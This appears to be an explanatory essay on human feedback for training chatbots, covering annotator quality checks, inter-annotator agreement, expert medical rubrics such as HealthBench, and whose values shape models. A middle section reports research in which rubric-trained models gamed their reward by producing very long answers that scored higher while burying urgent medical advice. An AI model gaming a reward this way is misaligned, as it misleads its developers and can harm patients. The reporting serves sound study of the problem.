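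Careful review should catch mistakes that a quick reading would miss, but it takes longer, so annotators have a reason to skip steps. A common way to check whether they do is to mix in questions with known answers, called golden questions. If each question has two choices, someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right in a set of five, and less than a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right in a set of 20.

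*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of test in an experiment with 90 workers on the research platform Prolific. One used obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". The other used ordinary-looking pairs of answers for which a reward model was very confident about which was better. Workers who passed either test were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed, but the difference was larger with the ordinary-looking pairs, probably because a worker who spots a test can pay attention to it and then go back to clicking quickly.

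Adding more test questions helps less than expected if annotators respond to the rules. Suppose a worker gets a bonus for answering 80% of the golden questions correctly, and anyone who reads one of these easy pairs gets it right. A worker who reads 60% of the pairs and guesses the rest will score 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.50), or 80%, on average. With only a few test questions, this worker could easily fail by bad luck, and so has a reason to read more. With hundreds, reading slightly more than 60% makes the bonus almost certain. The same paper proves more generally that uncertainty about who will pass falls much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict, because workers adjust their effort to the pass mark. Raising the pass mark would help, but careful people would then lose the bonus for occasional slips.

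Golden questions also have to be easy, since the developer must be sure of the answer. They can show whether annotators read the answers, but not how well they judge a difficult pair. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. They argue that this can work better than comparing annotators with an expert, because careful people have different preferences. The check can expose someone who clicks at random, since they would contradict an earlier choice half the time, but not someone who always picks the longer answer, since their choices would be perfectly consistent.

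Neither check works well for users. A company can't choose what they ask, and few would agree to judge the same answers twice.

### What does agreement between annotators show?

Researchers often report how often two annotators make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so a fairer measure subtracts chance:

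(0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45,

where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other studies use slightly different formulas with the same scale.

| What people judged | Study | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer's message was positive, negative or neutral | Nam and colleagues | 0.72 |
| The topic of a chatbot conversation | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.46 |
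| Which of two answers was better | Ouyang and colleagues | 0.45 |
| How far an attack on a chatbot had succeeded | Ganguli and colleagues | 0.32 |
| Whether an exchange had gone well for the user | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.13 |

The tasks in the top and bottom rows are fairly similar, but the results are far apart. This may be partly because Nam and colleagues selected 50 messages for each category, which made clearly pleased or annoyed messages much more common than in an ordinary log. The bottom row suggests that outsiders often can't tell from a conversation whether the user got what they wanted.

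The 72.6% agreement rate could reflect mistakes, real differences in preference, or both. If every pair had one right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, each annotator would have been right about 84% of the time, since (0.84 × 0.84) + (0.16 × 0.16) is about 0.73. But the same rate could arise if everybody judged carefully and, in a typical pair, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences between answers varied widely within each country. Discarding annotators who often disagree with the majority may therefore remove people with less common preferences along with the careless ones.

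High agreement among annotators can be misleading. If they all choose the longer answer, they will agree every time, even when that answer is wrong. Paying people for matching the majority makes this worse, because it rewards them for guessing what their colleagues will choose. An annotator who notices a subtle error in the more polished answer could lose money by reporting it.

### Annotators who use chatbots

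Agreement could also be high because several annotators asked the same chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Mechanical Turk write summaries for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They used keystrokes and a program that detects generated text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

More recent figures depend heavily on the platform. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a five-minute survey about drones and flagged participants as suspected AI users if they repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used a model, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related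 internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, who had probably seen more data and may be better at spotting such answers, the share was 60%. Most of the 44 removed the answers, but about one in seven kept at least some without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

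Many of these researchers treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI weren't faster than the others. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Politely asking people not to use AI may do more where they are already fairly honest. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected nobody in the group they had asked.

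All of these studies concern written answers, and there seems to be little direct evidence about preference judgements. A worker could paste two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and click on its choice without leaving any generated text to detect. The closest evidence comes from a multiple-choice comprehension question in Xu and Malkin's survey, which 67% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. The chatbots the researchers tried all answered it correctly, so some people who used AI for the written questions seem to have clicked carelessly on the rest.

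The effect on training would depend on which shortcut paid workers took. Unlike random clicks, a chatbot's choices would make the data look cleaner than it is. Written answers from people suspected of using AI resembled one another more than other people's did, and the same is probably true of their judgements. A reward model trained on those choices would learn a chatbot's preferences, while its developer believed they came from people. Users have much less reason to let a chatbot choose for them, since nobody pays them for clicking.

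### What can each of them see?

Even a conscientious annotator can judge only part of what matters. The annotator can tell which of two answers about the dripping tap is clearer, longer, more polite or more confident, but has to do research to check whether the advice is correct, and can't find out whether it worked for this particular tap. Choosing the more confident and detailed answer is a sensible shortcut if such answers are usually right. But the reward model learns the shortcut too, and a chatbot trained against it can become more confident and detailed without becoming more accurate. According to 凤凰网, people in the industry worried that training on such ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful.

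Users know what they wanted and can often find out whether an answer worked, but they may rate it before they find out. A person who gives the tap advice a thumbs-up has probably read it but not yet tried it. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one that they don't understand. Users may also approve of an answer because it flatters them. Their advantage is greatest when the result comes quickly, as when a programmer runs the suggested code and returns with an error message.

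Developers can test automatically whether code runs, but they have no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their fields.

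## What do domain experts add?

If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest and drink water, the patient and an ordinary annotator might find the answer clear and reassuring, but a physician would notice that it doesn't warn the patient to get emergency help. Experts can supply this knowledge by writing example answers or rubrics, checking whether answers are correct, or testing how a chatbot behaves in dangerous situations.

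### From writing answers to judging them

An expert's answer can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, but it helps only if it is better than what the model would write. In medicine, developers can no longer assume this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could edit answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models to improve them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians did. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, so the scores may be biased towards its own style.

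OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with answers written by physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's answers higher, so training it to copy the physicians' answers would probably have made it worse.

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing a better one, so experts can still help a model that writes better than they do. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 answers and their feedback becomes rubrics. Developers can also use a small number of careful checks to guide the labeling of many more answers. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had language models label new pairs of answers, giving them similar pairs that people had already verified as examples to follow. Those people weren't necessarily domain experts, but the procedure would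 suit physicians, whose time is expensive.

Experts are also useful for safety tests. A chemist could tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, which Anthropic's crowdworkers may not have known. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, takes about a third of its examples from physicians' attempts to find weaknesses in models. Experts may notice a fault that no test covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did when they sensed a problem with an update to GPT-4o.

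*VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test for chatbots whose users may be at risk of suicide. Clinicians developed its rubric, which covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, responds supportively and respects the limits of its role. A language model applies the rubric, and it can fail to reproduce some of the clinicians' judgement. In preliminary results from the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians rated chatbots' behaviour as "actively damaging" 7% of the time, but an early version of the judge model never used that rating.

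### How physicians' criteria become a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Once the judge model has decided which criteria an answer meets, the score is

score = (points for good features − penalties) / (total positive points available).

In this invented example, a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C.

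| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists danger signs such as trouble breathing | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to check the temperature again | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests keeping up regular feeds | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% | 12/20 = 60% |

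Answer B scores as well as answer A even though it leaves out the most important advice. Answer C scores highest even though it recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. Raising the aspirin penalty to the maximum of 10 points would only lower C's score to match the other two. Every criterion here is medically sensible, so the problem is adding up the points.

The judge model introduces errors too, although physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. They judged a criterion to be met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Agreement beyond chance was therefore roughly 0.36, below the 0.45 for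 OpenAI's contractors choosing between answers, though the tasks differed. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

Physicians' answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. Physicians may lose points for answering briefly, since a rubric that lists many useful details favours answers that include them all.

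### Using the score as a reward

A rubric can replace the reward model in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a judge model scores each one using the rubric, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses physicians' criteria and points from HealthBench as the starting rubrics for training.

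Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using expert knowledge to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained it on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points. A reference answer is a good answer to the same prompt, which the judge or the rubric writer can consult.

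| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Copying experts gave the worst result, and physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a language model derived from reference answers. An expert may therefore only need to write or approve one good answer and let a model turn it into criteria. But Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, so the scores could include points that a more careful judge would not have awarded.

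Model-written rubrics seem weakest on mistakes to avoid. In one experiment, removing all the criteria about pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating a model's worst errors often takes human intuition and domain expertise. Physicians pay more attention to errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that criteria about correctness or things to leave out carried 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, but only 8.6% in the automatically generated rubrics used for training.

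### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of its points from automatically generated medical rubrics, then scored its answers using two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. Its score on criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, that physicians had agreed on for whole types of situation fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

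After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 cases explains why such answers scored well. Adding the name of a relevant item, without analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

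The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. In the fever example, if the criteria for referral and feeds were in the same group, answer B could no longer make up for the missing referral by mentioning feeds. The researchers also gave each group a rule that cancelled its credit for failures such as delaying urgent care. With both changes, the score on the agreed criteria rose to 36.8 without any loss on the others, but it was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. AI judges scored all of these answers, but two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

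Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar conflict. Three leading models judging medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the training rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Experts can therefore help by judging whole answers after training, including against criteria not used in training.

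### Do experts and crowdworkers choose the same answers?

A simpler way to use expertise than rubrics is to have experts, rather than crowdworkers, choose between answers. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six models' answers, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair, so the two groups' choices can be compared.

Jha (2026) reanalysed these judgements in *Whose Gold?*. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, though many of these disagreements were between a winner and a tie, which counted as a separate label. To avoid split votes, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these items, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of cases, and the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Across all items, the share with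 opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule used to settle split votes.

Expertise may not cause all these differences. Jha also compared the creators of MT-Bench with the experts they had recruited, and the two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items. Comparing two separate groups of crowdworkers would show how much any two groups differ, but Jha doesn't provide that comparison.

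Despite these differences, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. This can happen because reversals can cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers compare chatbots X and Y 1,000 times and choose X 550 times. If experts reverse 46 of X's wins and 46 of Y's, they disagree with the crowdworkers on 9.2% of the pairs, but X still wins 550 times.

A reward model, however, learns from each pair separately. In the 92 reversed pairs, the experts' labels push the two scores in the opposite direction from the crowdworkers' labels. If the experts usually chose the more accurate answer in these pairs and the crowdworkers the more fluent one, reward models trained on the two sets of labels could learn different standards, even though both sets rank X and Y the same. If the reversals followed no pattern, they would mostly add noise. Jha did not train reward models on either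 set, so the effect on training is a conjecture.

The unchanged ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates those two had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance of the ranking changing would be 86%.

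Replacing experts with a judge model may lose some of what they add. All three judge models that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Expert disagreement matters most where a bad answer could lead to someone's death. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists evaluated 360 answers from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session practising with the rubric, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

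The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(remaining)].

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. V(raters) is the variance from some psychiatrists being stricter overall than others, and V(remaining) covers everything else, including different reactions to the same answer. If all three psychiatrists gave identical ratings, the ICC would be 1. An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, and the ICCs here ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556.

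Suicide was among the subjects on which raters disagreed most in the study by Jafari and colleagues. For answers to messages about suicide, ratings were on average 0.598 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Three ratings of 2, 3 and 4 would give 0.67, and ratings of 3, 4 and 4 would give 0.44. The paper reports the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher than for suicide, at 0.602, so suicide was not clearly the most disputed subject.

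The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings and attribute their disagreement to competing clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. B cared most about whether the answer would encourage the user to seek help, and C about the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave a high rating only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4 on boundaries.

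### Are clinical philosophies the real cause?

With 163 answers, chance can't explain that disagreement, but three psychiatrists are too few to show that their philosophies caused it. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from the habits of the person who held it. Another psychiatrist who put safety first might have disagreed with A just as often. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the variation may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

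The rubric probably contributed to the disagreement too. For boundaries, a 2 means "No disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a psychiatrist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C could reasonably focus on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral.

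On the harm rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest average for severity, 4.73. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as C seeing the most harm, which fits their account of C as the most demanding psychiatrist, but according to the rubric it means C saw the least. Ratings so close to the top of the scale also tend to lower the ICC, because they leave little difference between answers to measure.

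More practice with a rubric might improve agreement, but it is unclear by how much. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question, and the researchers partly blamed limited training. The three psychiatrists had practised for 90 minutes and still agreed poorly.

HealthBench provides a larger test, with simpler yes-or-no judgements. If philosophies made some physicians consistently stricter than others, knowing who gave a judgement should help to predict it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, while the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% remained unexplained, so philosophies could still affect judgements in certain cases.

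Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Psychiatrist B said in an interview that when raters have to imagine the user, they may imagine different people. Still, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

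### What can expertise settle?

Expertise can settle a question when professionals share evidence about the answer. For example, physicians can establish that a six-week-old baby with a fever needs urgent care and shouldn't have aspirin, and a crowdworker who thinks otherwise is wrong. Here, a few expert judgements can correct many by non-experts.

Yes-or-no criteria settle less when professionals agree on what an answer contains but not on how much each part matters. The boundaries rating could become two such criteria: whether the chatbot states that it is an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would then probably agree on nearly every answer, but someone would still have to assign the points. If A gave 8 of 10 points to the recommendation and C gave 8 to the AI statement, an answer with only the recommendation would score 80% under A's rubric and 20% under C's. Averaging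 the original ratings doesn't resolve the disagreement either. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, but neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit the original rubric's description of a 3, which is a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still too directive.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping the ratings separate where the approaches conflict. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its users. A general chatbot can't use one approach so easily, because a user who mentions feeling hopeless might be in immediate danger or might just want to talk.

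## Whose values does each source carry into the model?

A developer who trains a model on people's judgements assumes that those judgements identify good answers. What "good" means depends on whether the judges are users, annotators or experts.

### What each source treats as good

Training on users' ratings treats an answer as good if it satisfies the user at that moment. The best argument for this is that users know what they want. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith and others would not, and people writing a policy in advance can't know which a given user would want. The main weakness is that a rating reflects one person's wishes at one time. People can like answers that are bad for them, and they have little reason to consider anyone else when rating.

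When annotators follow guidelines, the developer's written policy defines what counts as a good answer. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, contractors could favour a more helpful answer over a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, at most slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medicine and law. A rule like this gives many annotators one standard and can protect people who aren't in the conversation. But a few people write it, and their mistakes affect every judgement. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. The team also hired contractors partly for agreeing with its own judgements, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement, so its values entered through recruitment as well as instructions.

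Relying on expert judgement means treating professional norms as good. Professionals often know what happens when people follow advice, and many have a duty to the people they advise. However, a profession's norms don't settle every case, as the three psychiatrists' ratings showed. Expertise also has limits even when nobody disputes the facts. A physician can estimate the risks of an operation, but that doesn't entitle them to decide which risks a patient should accept.

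One model can reflect several groups' values. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to their contractors, themselves and the customers who supplied the prompts. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Many were also building products for other people, whose interests could differ from the customers' own. For example, a customer might want people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

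### Who is in each group?

Published figures on annotators are incomplete. For *Community Alignment*, a dataset collected in 2025, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table gives figures for two of these five countries, along with results from a voluntary survey that 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered.

| Group | Country and language | Age | Completed higher education |
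|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; mostly English speakers | 74% under 35 | 89% |
| Community Alignment, US | English | 42% under 35 | 77% |
| Community Alignment, India | Hindi or English | 74% under 35 | 82% |
| ChatGPT users | Worldwide; over half mainly use a language other than English | Under-35s send the largest share of messages | Not reported |
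| HealthBench physicians | 60 countries | Not reported | All |

The largest known gap is in language. A language classifier labelled about 96% of InstructGPT's data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 most active ChatGPT users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Even Community Alignment, in which 66% of comparisons are not in English, required annotators to know some English because the instructions were in English.

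The age gap seems smaller, since both groups are fairly young. Quartz reported that in OpenAI's 2025 study, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who gave their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that the share from people over 35 has grown since then, but that under-35s still sent the most messages in early 2026. Older annotators are hard to recruit. Zhang and colleagues found that people over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call.

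None of these figures describe the users who leave ratings. Annotator pools can also change a lot between projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 annotators who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American. Two years later, most of InstructGPT's surveyed contractors came from other countries.

### How much does it matter who is asked?

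Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They paid participants £9 an hour but gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. Participants wrote their own prompts, some of which had to concern their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM is therefore paid annotation that doesn't follow a developer's policy, although the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

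The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Different groups talked about somewhat different subjects, which may explain part of this. But people also disagreed when they asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

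Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer that asks a sample of people to rate the models and gives everyone the winner. When the sample was 100 white Americans, the chosen model was rated well on average by the whole US population, but people who weren't white were worse off than they would have been with a representative sample. Even the most popular model for the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with up to three others, so most people would have preferred a different model whichever one the developer chose.

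PRISM participants gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage, so a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse less often, even when a developer's guidelines call for a refusal. PRISM's many controversial prompts make it better evidence about values than about everyday tasks such as editing an email.

Differences in how groups of people rate answers can carry over into a model trained on their ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. With other characteristics held constant, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on ratings from contrasting groups differed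 by 3.4 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

But people in the same group often disagreed too. Within each group, agreement beyond chance on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44. Balancing a sample by gender, politics or ethnicity may therefore prevent some bias, but a person's group is a poor guide to what they will think of an answer.

### When all the answers are alike

People can express a preference only for something they are offered. Zhang and colleagues used their survey of representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total, to test whether models offer enough choice. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with public speaking, and chose from four answers. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from the open model Llama 3.3.

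Most of the requests used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, many people leaned towards each end of each scale. Differences between countries were small compared with differences within them, so giving each country its own model wouldn't solve the problem.

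The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. In English, all 21 models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's overall preferences fell within the range the models covered. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture.

This limits what annotators can teach a model, because developers usually produce the candidate answers by running a model several times independently. Suppose it gives a traditional answer 4% of the time. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is

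1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%.

That happens to match the average Zhang and colleagues measured for traditional answers. In the other 85% of sets, an annotator who would have chosen a traditional answer has to pick a different one, which the dataset records as the annotator's preference.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write a set of four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

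They then tested whether a model could learn each value from the different sets of answers. A GPT-4o judge picked the answers that best fitted the value, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices, using fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows how often the judge rated the trained model's answers as a better fit for the value than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change.

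| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

PRISM's own answers came from 21 models, so recruiting varied people and using many models was not enough. Varied answers from a single model worked much better. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. This is a fair test of whether a preference can be learned, but it doesn't show that people who hold these values would like the trained model.

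Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons. They reversed ordinary guidelines by telling annotators to follow their own opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request.

The method still depends on the model to vary the values in its answers, so a value the model leaves out won't appear in the data. Users can add that value when they reply in their own words. For example, someone shown two secular answers can't request a prayer by clicking on one of them, but can ask for one in the next message.

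### What happens when opposite preferences are pooled?

Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer a religious answer to the message about loss, and 40% always prefer a secular one. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, it shows only that the religious answer won 60% of the time. One mildly undecided person, who leaned slightly towards the religious answer, would produce the same figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is

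d = log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41.

Nobody in this group has such a weak preference. Training can then turn the small gap, d, into a large difference in behaviour. With the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which discourages drifting from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the religious answer by exp(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The model then gives the religious answer 98% of the time, and the 40% who wanted a secular one almost never get it.

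Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer answer B to answer A, while the other 10% find B offensive.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% of people | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A is better on average. But the 90% majority choose B 62% of the time and the minority almost never do, so B wins about 56% of comparisons (0.9 × 62%). Standard training would therefore favour B.

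More data wouldn't help. If everyone in a second population preferred B by 0.24 points, B would again win 56% of comparisons, but this time it would be better on average. The two populations produce identical anonymous data but have opposite correct answers, so no method can be right about both. Shirali and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least two types of people, anonymous choices can't reliably reveal which answer has the highest average value.

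Knowing that two choices came from the same person helps, even if the developer knows nothing else about that person. In the earlier 60/40 split, for example, each annotator might judge two similar messages about loss.

| One person's two choices | 60% always religious, 40% always secular | Everyone undecided, choosing religious 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Religious both times | 60% | 36% |
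| Secular both times | 40% | 16% |
| One of each | 0% | 48% |

Religious choices make up 60% of the total in both columns, but the developer can tell from the pairs which population it has. Shirali and colleagues use linked choices like these to estimate how much people differ and to approximately correct DPO.

An exact solution needs much more, such as a label from every type of person on every pair of answers. They prove that even with those labels, when there are more than three types, a method that trains the chatbot directly on the labels can reliably find the best average only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use those pairs by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more resources.

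Many datasets don't link choices to the people who made them. Anthropic HH doesn't, whereas PRISM and Community Alignment do. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money, so disagreements didn't show up. A company's deployment log can link one user's ratings through their account, so real user conversations could be especially useful for tracing whose values enter the model, if the developer keeps that link.

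When several people have rated the same answer, developers can also keep all of their ratings. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's view. Keeping them all also provided more training data, which may explain part of the benefit.

Averaging is also difficult because it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap between two responses' scores means that a person chooses consistently, so someone who always picks British spelling could appear to feel as strongly as someone who always rejects a racist joke. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

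### Should models follow users or published principles?

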